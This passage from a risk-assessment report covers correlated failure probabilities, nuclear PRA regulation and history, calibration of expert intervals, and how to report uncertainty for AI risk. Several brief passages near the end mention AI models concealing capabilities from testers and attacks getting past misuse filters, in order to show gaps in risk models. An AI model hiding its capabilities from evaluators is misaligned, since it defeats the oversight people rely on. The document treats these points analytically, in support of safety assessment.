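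Suppose the failure probability p is the same for both valves, with a median of 1 in 1,000 and an error factor of 10, and that the valves fail independently once p is known. The mean of p is then 1 in 375. Squaring it gives 1 in 141,000 for the chance that both valves fail. But the correct figure is the mean of p², because a high p makes both failures more likely at once:

mean of p² = (mean of p)² + variance of p

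For a lognormal distribution, the mean of the square is exp(σ²) times the square of the mean. With an error factor of 10, exp(σ²) is 7.1, so the chance that both valves fail is about 1 in 20,000.

The ratio rises quickly with uncertainty and with the number of components. For two valves, it is 1.6 with an error factor of 3 and 72 with an error factor of 30. For three valves with an error factor of 10, it is about 360. The accident sequence described earlier, with three separately estimated failures, had a mean 19 times its median. If one uncertain probability governed all three failures, the mean would be about 6,700 times the median.

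Published examples show smaller errors because their distributions are narrower. Drouin and colleagues use data on two valves from a 1981 paper by Apostolakis and Kaplan. Ignoring the correlation in that case makes the mean 2.7 times too low and the variance 51 times too low. Deng finds a factor of 3 for a pair of motor-driven pumps and about 1.5 for a pair of emergency diesel generators, whose failure rate is better known.

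A simulation can easily correct this by drawing one failure rate on each pass and using it for every component that relies on the same data. Analysts must also include this correlation before they simplify the model. A reactor model contains an enormous number of failure combinations, so analysts usually discard those with frequencies below a cutoff, such as one in a billion per year. If they calculate the frequencies without the correlation, they may discard combinations that belong above the cutoff.

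The state-of-knowledge correlation links what analysts believe about the valves. A model needs to account separately for common-cause failure, in which a single event such as a flood or a maintenance error disables several components. Similarly, if an AI developer relied on two misuse filters and estimated both miss rates from one set of tests, multiplying the mean miss rates would understate the chance that an attack gets past both, even if the filters worked in completely different ways.

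### Proposed changes in 2026

The NRC is revising many of its reactor regulations under a May 2025 executive order that called for "determinate and data-backed thresholds" in safety assessments. It published a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, on 16 July 2026. An NRC presentation with the same title (2026) gave December 2026 as the estimated date for the final rule.

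Plant owners can already make some changes without asking the NRC first, and one part of the proposal would let them use core damage and large early release frequencies to show that a change qualifies. According to a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the change must add less than 1 in 2 million per year to the core damage frequency, and the plant's total must stay below 1 in 10,000 per year. The NRC takes both frequency measures from the 2018 revision of Regulatory Guide 1.174, which is still the latest version on its list of guides.

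Draft guide DG-1454 uses an upper percentile instead of the mean. It sorts the faults that can start an accident by the upper 95% confidence bound on their annual frequency. If the bound is at least 1 in 10,000, designers must analyse the fault with traditional conservative methods. If it is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, they can use realistic assumptions, and if it is lower, they can generally leave the fault out.

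In most cases, this is stricter than using the mean. A fault with a median of 1 in 80,000 and an error factor of 10 has a mean of 1 in 30,000, well below the first threshold. Its 95th percentile is 1 in 8,000, so it would receive the conservative analysis. The caution is reasonable for a screening rule, since nobody will look again at a fault once it has been screened out.

For the rarest faults, the "confidence" bound will have to be the 95th percentile of a distribution that rests partly on engineering models and judgement. Showing from operating records alone that a fault was rarer than 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 reactor-years without a single occurrence, and all the world's power reactors together have run for roughly 20,000.

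The Advisory Committee supports the approach but points out that it could be confused with an existing method for licensing advanced reactors. That method also sorts events by frequency, but it uses different cutoffs and the frequency of the whole accident sequence, not just the starting fault. If a fault happens once in 5,000 years and the backup system fails 1 time in 100, the whole sequence happens once in 500,000 years. The NRC chose to use the starting fault's frequency because calculating sequence frequencies would typically require a full risk assessment.

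### Estimates that span many orders of magnitude

AI risk estimates can easily be so uncertain that the mean exceeds the 95th percentile. Suppose an assessor's 90% credible interval for the annual probability of an AI catastrophe runs from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1 in 100,000, and the error factor is 1,000. The lognormal formula gives a mean of 6.7%, nearly seven times the top of the interval.

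This answer is wrong because a lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so it allows probabilities above 100%. The fitted curve gives a 0.3% chance of such values, and they supply 93% of the mean. Counting them all as 100% lowers the mean to 0.8%. Fitting a normal distribution to the log-odds instead, which keeps every probability below 100%, gives a mean of about 0.6%. All three versions have the same median and 5th and 95th percentiles, to within rounding.

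An expert who gave only those percentiles has therefore barely constrained the mean, which depends mostly on the curve the analyst chooses. It is better to ask about the tail directly, for example what chance the expert gives to an annual probability above 10%. Under the capped lognormal, that chance is 1.4%, which the expert may think is far too high or too low. The analyst can also check the mean by asking whether the assessor would use 0.8% as the probability for a bet on next year. An assessor who would never do so should change the distribution.

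Estimating the mean and percentiles by simulation can also take many random draws. Deng calculated how many an analyst needs for a 90% confidence interval no wider than 2% of the estimate. For a lognormal frequency with an error factor of 10, the mean needs about 170,000 draws and the 95th percentile 237,000. Deng's formulas imply that the mean needs more draws than the 95th percentile once the error factor exceeds about 13, although Deng concludes that percentiles need more. At an error factor of 100, the mean needs about 69 million draws and the 95th percentile fewer than a million. With only 10,000 draws at that error factor, the standard error of the mean would be half the mean.

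### The case for the median or an upper percentile

These problems give the median some appeal. It hardly depends on the shape of the tail, so it is a fair way to compare two assessors' views of the likely order of magnitude. It also converts easily between time periods. The industrial accident in the first section had a median frequency of 1 in 1,000 per year, which gives a median probability of 3.0% over 30 years. The same conversion overstates the mean, as it did for the plant with two possible rates. The accident's mean frequency of 1 in 375 per year converts to 7.7% over 30 years, but the mean probability is 6.6%. A reader who has only the published mean would need the rest of the distribution to calculate the correct figure.

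However, the median can leave out almost half of what an assessor believes. If an assessor gives a 51% chance that a technology is harmless and a 49% chance that it has a 10% probability of causing a catastrophe, their median estimate of the risk is zero and their mean is 4.9%. A sensible regulator would not base a decision on that median.

An upper percentile is usually the cautious choice. It suits a rule that requires high confidence that a risk is below a limit, or one that decides which risks to stop studying. But it doesn't reflect how high the risk could be above that percentile. For example, a fault with an error factor of 1,000 and a 95th percentile of 0.9 in a million per year would fall below the draft guide's lower threshold of 1 in a million, although its mean is about 6 in a million.

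Weighing harm against benefit requires the mean, but the mean can depend on the tail, the part of the distribution with the least evidence. Replacing the mean with the median hides this dependence without removing it, so the analyst should keep the mean and explain how they set the shape of the tail.

The percentiles cannot replace the mean either, because real distributions are often not lognormal. One of Surry's seven accident types is a leak of reactor coolant through a connected low-pressure system outside the containment building. NUREG-1150 gives it a 5th percentile of 0.000038 per million years and a 95th percentile of 5.3. A reader who assumed a lognormal distribution would calculate a mean of about 9, but the reported mean is 1.6. The AI assessor's report would likewise need to give the mean of 0.8%, the median of 1 in 100,000, and the 5th and 95th percentiles of 1 in 100 million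 and 1 in 100. It would also need to state that the distribution is lognormal, with values above 100% counted as 100%.

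## Choosing the width of the interval

It is customary, but not necessary, to report a 90% interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Statisticians often report 95% intervals. Forecasters often give the interquartile range, which runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile and contains 50% of their probability. The IPCC uses both a "likely" range, with a probability of at least 66%, and a "very likely" range, with at least 90%.

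### Converting one belief between widths

Take an assessor whose distribution for an accident's annual frequency is lognormal, with a median of 1 in 10,000 and an error factor of 10. A reader can work out any central interval in three steps:

1. Look up z, the number of standard deviations on each side of the centre of a normal distribution that hold the chosen probability.
2. Calculate k = (error factor)^(z/1.645).
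3. Divide the median by k for the lower bound and multiply it by k for the upper bound. The upper bound divided by the lower is then k².

| Width | z | k | Interval | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.674 | 2.6 | 1 in 26,000 to 1 in 3,900 | 7 |
| 66% | 0.954 | 3.8 | 1 in 38,000 to 1 in 2,600 | 14 |
| 90% | 1.645 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 95% | 1.960 | 15.5 | 1 in 155,000 to 1 in 640 | 240 |

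A company that published the first row would look much more certain than one that published the last, although both hold the same belief.

One-sided statements cause a similar confusion. An "upper 95% bound" is the top of the 90% interval (1 in 1,000 here), not of the 95% interval. Murray and colleagues want AI risk models to support statements of, for example, 90% confidence that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. That puts $1 billion at the 10th percentile, the bottom of an 80% interval.

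The conversion works only if the reader knows the shape of the distribution. The 50% interval alone, from 1 in 26,000 to 1 in 3,900, doesn't show how far the tails extend. If the assessor's belief is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the top of the 90% interval is 30 times the bottom. The ratio is 100 for a lognormal distribution, and about 150,000 if the logarithm follows a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. In the Cauchy case, the 90% interval runs from 1 in 3.9 million to 1 in 26.

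Converting from a wider interval to a narrower one is much safer. If the assessor publishes the 90% interval, with a ratio of 100, the same three shapes give ratios of 13, 7 and 2 for the 50% interval. These ratios differ by a factor of 6, compared with 5,000 in the other direction.

For pooled distributions, the lognormal rule can err in the opposite direction and make the interval too wide. The section on combining experts describes a linear pool of two experts with medians of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Those medians are the pool's quartiles, so the upper end of its 50% interval is 100 times the lower end. The lognormal rule would convert this to a 90% interval with a ratio of about 75,000, but the actual ratio is about 550. Panels on AI risk may well split into two camps like this.

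In *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) tested the inward conversion on experts' answers from 17 studies that used Cooke's method. The experts had given five percentiles, and the researchers tried to recover the 25th and 75th from the other three, first with a stepped distribution and then with a smooth, bell-shaped one. Neither distribution predicted those values well. The smooth curve mostly put too much probability in the middle, so the experts' own 50% intervals tended to be wider than the curve implied.

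### Climate sensitivity at two widths

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the long-term warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021) gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C.

These ranges provide a check on the conversion. If the likely range holds exactly 66% and the distribution is lognormal, the 90% interval should be 2.1 to 4.7°C. A normal distribution gives 2.0 to 4.5°C. The published upper bound is higher than both, so the IPCC apparently judged the upper tail to be longer than either curve implies. It also had only medium confidence in that bound, but high confidence in the lower one. A lognormal fitted to the very likely range gives a 66% interval of 2.4 to 4.1°C, which matches the published range when rounded to the nearest half degree.

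The Fifth Assessment Report (2013) gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C and no best estimate. The width of the likely range halved over the next eight years, from 3°C to 1.5°C. But a reader who compared the older likely range with the newer very likely range would find both 3°C wide, and might conclude that scientists had learned only that the answer was half a degree higher.

Strictly, neither report's ranges have an exact probability, since an author could also call an 80% range "likely". In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) treat even the 66% boundary as fuzzy. They prefer a full distribution or a numerical probability when report authors have enough information to give one.

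The Fifth Assessment Report also gave a separate probability for each tail: at most 5% for a climate sensitivity below 1°C and at most 10% for one above 6°C. A "very likely" range alone means only that the two tails together have a probability of at most 10%, and nearly all of that could be on the dangerous side.

### How often experts' intervals contain the truth

All these conversions assume that a 90% interval has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Most studies find that far fewer than 90% of such intervals contain it.

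Several of the results below come from a review in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008), which also reports two new experiments. The statistician Andrew Gelman discusses the Alpert and Raiffa result in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025). The blog post *How To Survey Confidence* quotes the result for the IDEA protocol's four-step questions.

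| Study | People and questions | Intended | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa, 1969 | Trainees in probability assessment | 50% | 33% |
| Hynes and Vanmarcke, 1970s | Seven geotechnical engineers, the height at which one embankment would fail | 50% | 0 of 7 |
| Speirs-Bridge and co-workers, 2010 | Experts answering four-step questions | 80% | 68% |
| Russo and Schoemaker, 1992 | Professionals in advertising, petroleum and money management | 90% and 95% | Mostly 40–60% |
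| Önkal and co-workers, 2003 | Experts and informed novices, exchange rates a day and a week ahead | 90% | 40–56% |
| McKenzie and colleagues | 43 IT professionals and 92 students, 40 questions each | 90% | 41% for percentages, 39% for quantities |
| Tomassini and co-workers, 1982 | Auditors, account balances | 98% | 93% |

McKenzie and colleagues asked IT professionals and students 20 questions about the IT industry and 20 about the students' university, so each group was expert on only half. Participants answered with ranges and were told to expect about four of the 40 to miss the true answer. On questions about percentages, their ranges contained the true answer 44% of the time in their own field and 41% outside it. The experts' ranges were closer to the truth but also narrower, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Expertise helped a little more on questions about quantities, with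 hit rates of 43% and 36%. Another 136 students, asked to predict the results for the percentage questions, expected experts to score 75%.

The way organisers ask for an interval can matter more than whom they ask. Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author cite an experiment in which people's 80% intervals contained the truth 39% of the time when they gave a range in one step, and 57% of the time when the researchers asked for the two bounds separately.

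Overconfidence isn't universal. The auditors did well, but they had detailed training, could revise their answers and were judging something close to their daily work. Budescu and Du (2007), in *Coherence and Consistency of Investors' Probability Judgments*, asked for intervals of several widths for a random sample of stocks and found that the answers were consistent and, in most cases, only slightly miscalibrated.

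The largest body of evidence on experts in their own fields comes from Cooke's collected panels. Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, analysed about 5,000 of the panels' 90% intervals and found that overconfidence varied significantly between studies, experts and questions. Rongen and colleagues studied 6,864 estimates from 49 later panels and found that too many true values fell in the tails.

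Researchers usually report how many of these experts fail Cooke's test, rather than their hit rate. Cooke and colleagues found that about three-quarters failed in the 49 later panels. An expert whose 90% intervals contain the truth half the time, and whose hits and misses are each split evenly between high and low, would fail a ten-question test about 75% of the time, so the results are roughly what a 50% hit rate would produce. The true average hit rate could be higher, because an expert can also fail by consistently guessing too high or too low.

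### Are narrower intervals better calibrated?

Gelman argues for 50% over 95% intervals in *Why I prefer 50% rather than 95% intervals* (2016) because they don't aim for unrealistic near-certainty and are easy to check, since half of them should contain the truth. They are also more stable to compute. Estimating the 75th percentile of a lognormal with an error factor of 10 takes about 98,000 random draws by Deng's formula, less than half as many as the 95th and about a quarter as many as the 97.5th. *What size predictive intervals should we use* makes a similar case for 80% over 95%, because models often break down in the tails.

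Whether narrow intervals are better calibrated depends partly on the measure. Alpert and Raiffa's result, a hit rate of 33% for 50% ranges, is what a normal distribution would produce if everyone's ranges were too narrow by a factor of 1.56. The same flaw would look like this at other widths:

| Intended | Actual hit rate | Misses ÷ intended misses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 1.3 |
| 66% | 46% | 1.6 |
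| 90% | 71% | 2.9 |
| 95% | 79% | 4.2 |

The shortfall is between 16 and 20 percentage points at every width. The underlying mistake is the same, and the wider intervals look worse only when measured by misses.

In practice, people do seem to judge the tails worse than the middle. Alpert and Raiffa also reported that 426 of 1,000 true values fell outside 98% ranges, so those ranges were too narrow by a factor of about 2.9, not 1.56. Tomassini's auditors gave 50% and 80% intervals that were too wide, but their 98% intervals were too narrow and missed 7% of the time instead of 2%. A single correction factor would not have fixed both errors.

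90% intervals are better than 50% intervals for detecting overconfidence, although results from 50% intervals are easier to understand. Suppose an analyst has 20 test questions and an expert whose ranges are too narrow by a factor of 1.56. A calibrated expert's 90% intervals would miss five or more answers 4% of the time, while this expert's would do so 74% of the time. With 50% intervals, the calibrated expert would have 14 or more misses 6% of the time, and the overconfident expert would have that many 47% of the time.

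Percentiles much more extreme than the 95th are almost impossible to test. An analyst needs 59 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one true value above a calibrated expert's 95th percentile, and 299 questions for the 99th. Cooke's panels typically use about ten. An expert's 99th percentile for an AI catastrophe is therefore a belief that nobody can check against a track record.

An expert can also game a test that counts only hits. A discussion of *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, the forum post that Mandelkern co-wrote, points out that someone who must give ten 90% intervals could make nine of them run from zero to infinity. A deliberately absurd tenth would then produce a perfect hit rate of 90%. Statisticians avoid this with the interval score, which penalises both width and misses:

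score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the truth falls outside

Here α is the intended miss rate, and a lower score is better. The multiplier is 4 for a 50% interval, 20 for a 90% interval and 40 for a 95% interval. Experts get the best average score by reporting their real percentiles, but only if the organisers fix the width in advance.

### Correcting for overconfidence

If 90% intervals typically contain the true value only half the time, an analyst might want to widen them all. Gelman suggests first writing down a reasonable range without aiming for any particular probability. Multiplying its width by about 1.5 gives a 50% interval, and multiplying the width of that interval by 3 gives a 95% interval. If the quantity must be positive, the widening is done on a logarithmic scale.

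This kind of correction has a large effect on estimates for rare events. Raising the hit rate of a 90% interval from 50% to 90% requires widening it by a factor of 2.4 if the distribution is normal. On a logarithmic scale, the same widening turns an error factor of 10 into one of 275. The mean rises from 2.7 times the median to about 340 times, which puts it above the 95th percentile. A median of 1 in 10,000 per year would then have a mean of about 1 in 30.

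The hit rates behind the correction come mostly from questions about business, markets and general knowledge. They are a good reason to distrust a narrow interval for AI risk, but a poor basis for multiplying its mean by more than 100. The psychologist Jonathan Baron, whose reply Gelman quotes, doubts that any mathematical fix will work consistently and thinks changing how people make their judgements might help more. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend one such change, having each author write down an uncertainty estimate before the group discusses it. An analyst who widens the experts' intervals should publish the originals too.

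### A standard width for AI

If AI developers were to adopt one width, 90% would be the best choice. Nuclear analysts already report 90% intervals, experts provide them in Cooke's method, and the IPCC's "very likely" range is close to that width, so readers could compare figures from these fields without converting them. Readers who need a narrower interval can get a rough one from the 90% interval, whereas a published 50% or 66% interval gives little information about the tails. A 95% interval would cover slightly more of the tails, but its bounds are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, which experts find harder to judge and analysts find harder to test.

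The 50% interval is better calibrated, but that advantage is less useful for catastrophes because the interval leaves out the top quarter of the assessor's belief. In the example with a median of 1 in 10,000, values in that quarter account for 77% of the mean. Readers may also mistake a 50% interval for a wider one out of habit, as Gelman warns in an older post.

Publishing several percentiles would avoid much of the need to choose a width. An assessor who gives the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles reports both the 50% and the 90% intervals and shows whether the distribution is lopsided. Rongen and colleagues conclude that asking experts for more percentiles is the best way to represent their beliefs. Mastrandrea and colleagues likewise advise authors who have a distribution to show it in a graph or give a range of percentiles.

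Asking for the 25th and 75th percentiles as well as the 5th, 50th and 95th gives experts more work, and the extra answers may not always reflect much thought. In Rongen and colleagues' data, about a fifth of the 25th percentiles were exactly halfway between the 5th and the median, which suggests that some experts were filling in a number by rule. The two extra percentiles also made almost no difference to the accuracy of the weighted panels. For a model with 50 parameters, an organisation could reasonably ask for three percentiles per parameter and publish five for the final result, which a simulation produces with no extra work.

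Even five percentiles don't describe the part of the distribution above the 95th, which may matter most. Suppose the assessor keeps the 90% interval of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 and the same distribution inside it. If the top 5% of the distribution lies just above 1 in 1,000, the mean is about 1 in 4,800 per year. If that 5% lies around 1 in 10, the mean is about 1 in 190. The published percentiles would be the same in both cases, but the expected harm would differ by a factor of 25.

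Widening the interval would not solve this, so the assessor should also publish a direct judgement of the tail, such as the probability that the annual frequency exceeds 1 in 100. For the lognormal in the example, that probability is about 1 in 2,000, while an assessor who puts the top 5% of their distribution around 1 in 10 would say about 5%. Neither number would be well tested, but without one, readers would have to guess, and they know less about the risk than the assessor does. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to quantify the tails if possible and otherwise to describe them in words. Someone assessing AI risk who can't defend a number could at least describe what would have to be true for the risk to be that high.

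## Stating what the interval leaves out

A computed interval usually covers only uncertainty about the model's parameters. It leaves out model uncertainty (which model or assumption is right) and completeness uncertainty (scenarios and causes that the analysis does not include). Reporting more percentiles, or judging the tail directly, cannot correct a mistake in the underlying model.

Analysts compute the interval by Monte Carlo simulation. Each pass draws new failure rates but runs them through the same event trees and fault trees, so the spread of the results reflects uncertainty about the rates but not about the trees. *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2022) describes parameter uncertainty as generally conditional on a specific model.

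Suppose engineers don't know whether a reactor needs one cooling pump or two after a certain fault. Their median failure probability for a pump is 1 in 100, with an error factor of 3, and they use the same uncertain value for both pumps. If one pump is enough, cooling fails only when both pumps fail. The median probability of that is 1 in 10,000, with a 90% credible interval of 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 1,100. If the reactor needs both pumps, cooling fails when either one does, which happens about 1 time in 50, or 22 times the top of that interval. Even a 10% chance that the reactor needs both would make the mean probability of cooling failure 11 times as high as it would be if one pump were certain to be enough.

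Analysts can include such doubts in the interval by weighting each version of the model, as they did in NUREG-1150 and do in SSHAC studies. Drouin and colleagues describe these as exceptions. Analysts usually pick one version and test the others separately.

### How nuclear analysts handle the rest

Under the NRC guidance by Drouin and colleagues, a plant owner reviews the model element by element and lists the places where analysts had to choose between credible alternatives. For each choice, the owner records which part of the model it affects, what the analysts assumed, how an alternative would change the model, and whether the assumption tends to overstate the risk.

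The owner can then drop the choices that don't affect the decision. For example, a request for more time to repair a diesel generator may involve only accidents that begin with a loss of outside power. The owner can also drop choices for which the field has a "consensus model", which has a published basis and which experts have reviewed and widely adopted. The owner then reruns the assessment with an alternative for each remaining choice, to find the "key" assumptions that could change the decision.

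Cautious assumptions belong on the list too. Licensing analyses often assume that a plant's batteries last two to four hours in a blackout, although they should last several hours longer if operators switch off unneeded equipment. Overstating one risk in this way can hide the importance of another, especially when the plant's owner uses the results to rank equipment.

For missing scenarios, the guidance relies on screening. Some need no calculation, such as an avalanche in the middle of a desert. Otherwise the analyst starts with a deliberately high estimate and refines it only as far as necessary. Suppose a model omits fires in a cable room, which start once in 1,000 years:

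1. A bounding estimate assumes that every fire destroys everything in the room and leads to core damage, which gives 1 in 1,000 per year.
2. A less extreme estimate allows for sprinklers that fail to stop 1 fire in 20, which gives 1 in 20,000.
3. A realistic estimate adds that equipment elsewhere fails to cool the core after only 1 in 1,000 of the remaining fires, which gives 1 in 20 million.

The last figure is below the guidance's cutoff for omitting a fire area, a core damage frequency of 1 in 10 million per year. (The cutoff for large early releases is lower.) Together, the omitted fire areas must also contribute less than 5% of the plant's core damage frequency from fire. Without a limit on the total, an analyst could split a large risk into pieces small enough to discard.

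Screening works only for scenarios that someone has thought of. Bensi and colleagues point out that analysts often study earthquakes, floods and high winds separately, so they may miss what happens when hazards combine. For scenarios that nobody has imagined, the NRC relies on safety margins, monitoring and several layers of protection.

### The Lewis report on the Reactor Safety Study

The NRC published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) in 1975, before any of this guidance existed. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the study's fault trees and event trees but not its statistics. They could not tell whether its estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that its stated uncertainty, a factor of 5 in either direction, was too small, but they did not have time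 to work out a replacement.

Much of the missing uncertainty came from models. The study's team analysed two reactors and extended the results to 98 others without estimating how much uncertainty this added. One of the two had an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated probability of one kind of core melt by a factor of 10, and many of the other reactors lacked one.

A striking example was the probability that three neighbouring control rods all fail to enter the core and stop the reaction. A single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, the probability for all three is 1 in a trillion. If 1% of single failures spread to the others, it is 1 in a million. The team took these as lower and upper bounds and used their geometric mean, 1 in a billion. An ordinary average would have given 1 in 2 million, 500 times as high, but the final error bounds did not reflect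 the choice of the geometric mean. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind", and they would have preferred bounds to a single figure.

The group accepted that no list of accident sequences can be complete and asked whether the omissions could double the total risk, but its members disagreed. Some thought that unknown sequences would add a small multiple at most, because important ones would probably have shown up in operation by then. The group was also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes contributed as little as the study claimed. NUREG-1150 later supported that doubt, finding that at Surry they accounted for 47% of the mean core damage frequency using one earthquake study and 77% using the other.

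The NRC accepted the findings in January 1979. In a policy statement that its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, it withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall accident risk reliable. Staff could still use the study to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. The NRC nevertheless supported wider use of PRA.

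Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after its feedwater pumps stopped, a relief valve stuck open and operators cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400's account of how accidents happen had held up better than its error bounds. It had identified small leaks, human error and disturbances like the pump stoppage as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this.

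### Comparing the estimates with accidents

A single accident is weak evidence about a rate. NRC staff had counted 659 reactor-years of experience with light-water reactors, the most common type, by the time of the Lewis report. At the study's median of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt over that experience was 3%, and at its upper bound of 1 in 4,000 it was 15%.

The operating record has since grown to roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. In that time, three accidents have destroyed or badly damaged the cores of five large power reactors: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, or one damaged core per 4,000.

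Whether this contradicts PRA depends partly on what the PRA includes. The table crudely applies Surry's mean frequencies worldwide and treats each mean as the exact rate.

| What the Surry estimate includes | Mean per million reactor-years | Accidents expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal events only | 40 | 0.8 | 5% |
| Also fire, and earthquakes from the second hazard study | 76 | 1.5 | 20% |
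| Also fire, and earthquakes from the first hazard study | 171 | 3.4 | 66% |

Someone who compared the record with the first row might conclude that PRA greatly understates risk. The last row fits the record well.

People also disagree about what to count. Chernobyl had an unstable Soviet design and lacked a Western-style containment building, so many engineers exclude it when judging PRAs of Western plants. The three Fukushima reactors can count as three failures or as one, since a single tsunami disabled them all. Counting only U.S. reactors leaves one accident in about 5,000 reactor-years. A broader count could add the partial fuel melting at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, for a total of eight damaged cores, or one per 2,500 reactor-years. In 2016, Thomas Rose and Trevor Sweeting estimated one core-melt accident per 3,704 reactor-years and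 found little or no sign that the industry's experience had lowered the rate.

Owners improved their plants after each accident, so the full accident record may overstate today's risk. But if analysts drop every accident whose cause has since been fixed, almost any record will look clean.

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* took the opposite view of WASH-1400. It concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, though it agreed that the error bars were too small, by a factor of 13. Dividing a core-melt mean of 1 in 12,000 per reactor-year by 12 gives 1 in 144,000. At that rate, the chance of at least one core melt in 5,000 U.S. reactor-years would be about 3%.

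The physicist Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis group, doubted that PRA could ever justify high confidence in a core-melt probability well below the limit set by experience. The record since then supports his caution. It does not show that PRA estimates are generally too low, because whether they appear too low depends on the scope of the estimate and which accidents are counted.

### Two sea-level ranges

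The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021) gave two sets of projections because part of its model was doubtful. These are its figures for the rise in global mean sea level by 2100 under very high greenhouse gas emissions, relative to the 1995–2014 average.

| Projection | Median | 17th to 83rd percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Processes that the authors could project with at least medium confidence | 0.77 m | 0.63–1.01 m |
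| Also ice-sheet processes in which they had low confidence | 0.88 m | 0.63–1.60 m |

Only the first range has the label "likely". The second includes processes that might break up the ice sheets faster, such as marine ice cliff instability. If the floating ice in front of an Antarctic glacier disintegrates, the cliff behind it may be too tall to support its own weight, and each collapse could expose another unstable cliff. The second range draws on Bamber's elicitation of ice-sheet specialists and on a model by Robert DeConto and colleagues that includes this process. The IPCC added that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150.

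Merging the two sets would have required a probability that the faster processes will occur. Scientists understand these processes poorly and have few observations to test the models against. The IPCC found the distribution of such processes too difficult to estimate, so it gave only "likely" ranges for sea level and no "very likely" ones.

The missing weight matters to anyone planning for the worst. The second set gives a 17% chance of a rise above 1.6 metres. A planner who gives that set a weight of 10% must allow for a chance of at least 1.7%, and one who gives it 50% must allow for at least 8.5%. Keeping the sets apart lets planners choose the weight and see how much it changes the chance. However, people may copy only the first range and build for a rise of 1 metre, although "likely" allows up to a 34% chance that the true value lies outside the range.

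### What AI risk models leave out

Suppose an AI developer estimates the annual probability that criminals use its model in a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage. The developer assumes one serious attempt a year, with four steps that each succeed about 10% of the time. It reports a mean of 1 in 10,000 and a 90% credible interval of 1 in 81,000 to 1 in 3,200.

The calculation treats the steps as independent. But an attacker who gets past the first step is probably more skilled than average, or has a better AI agent, and so is more likely to get past the rest. If each success raises the probability of the next step to 50%, the whole attack succeeds 1 time in 80, which is 40 times the top of the interval. Jackson and colleagues note that simpler models of cyber risk often treat such variables as independent or only weakly correlated. A Bayesian network can represent the links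 by giving each step a probability that depends on earlier steps, but experts find those probabilities hard to estimate.

The developer also assumes that its tests have found everything the model can do. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that testers are limited by the prompts and hazards they think of, and that open-ended testing cannot fully reveal capabilities that a model conceals. Suppose there is a 2% chance the tests missed a capability that would raise the annual probability of a successful attack to 5%. The mean becomes 1 in 910, and that possibility accounts for 91% of it. The developer's simulation could not have shown this because every pass assumed the test results were correct.

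The estimate also covers only one route to harm. Jackson and colleagues report that catalogues of AI risks are long and overlapping, and that current methods cannot handle so many interacting variables. Separate models of misuse and loss of control may miss disasters that involve both, just as separate studies of earthquakes and floods may miss their combined effects.

Some omissions make an estimate too high. Lewis and colleagues considered WASH-1400's omission of human adaptability a major source of overestimation. In 1975, operators at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama kept a reactor cool by improvising after a fire disabled much of its safety equipment. The developer's model may also leave out what victims do during an attack. If victims stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the mean falls to 1 in 20,000.

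### Can the missing part have a probability?

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight described a form of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues argue that advanced AI presents a deeper problem, because nobody can list the events. A drug regulator knows what liver damage looks like and mainly needs to learn how often a new drug causes it, but many harms from AI have not happened yet and nobody has thought of them. Standard probability theory starts with a defined set of outcomes. Carpenter and colleagues write that without one, "probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning".

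This objection is strong against a total that an analyst gets by adding up scenarios, but weaker against a direct judgement of the total. An assessor can estimate the probability that a cyberattack will cause more than $1 billion in damage next year, counting every unlisted route as "other". That probability is meaningful even if it is poorly founded, because such an attack will either happen or not.

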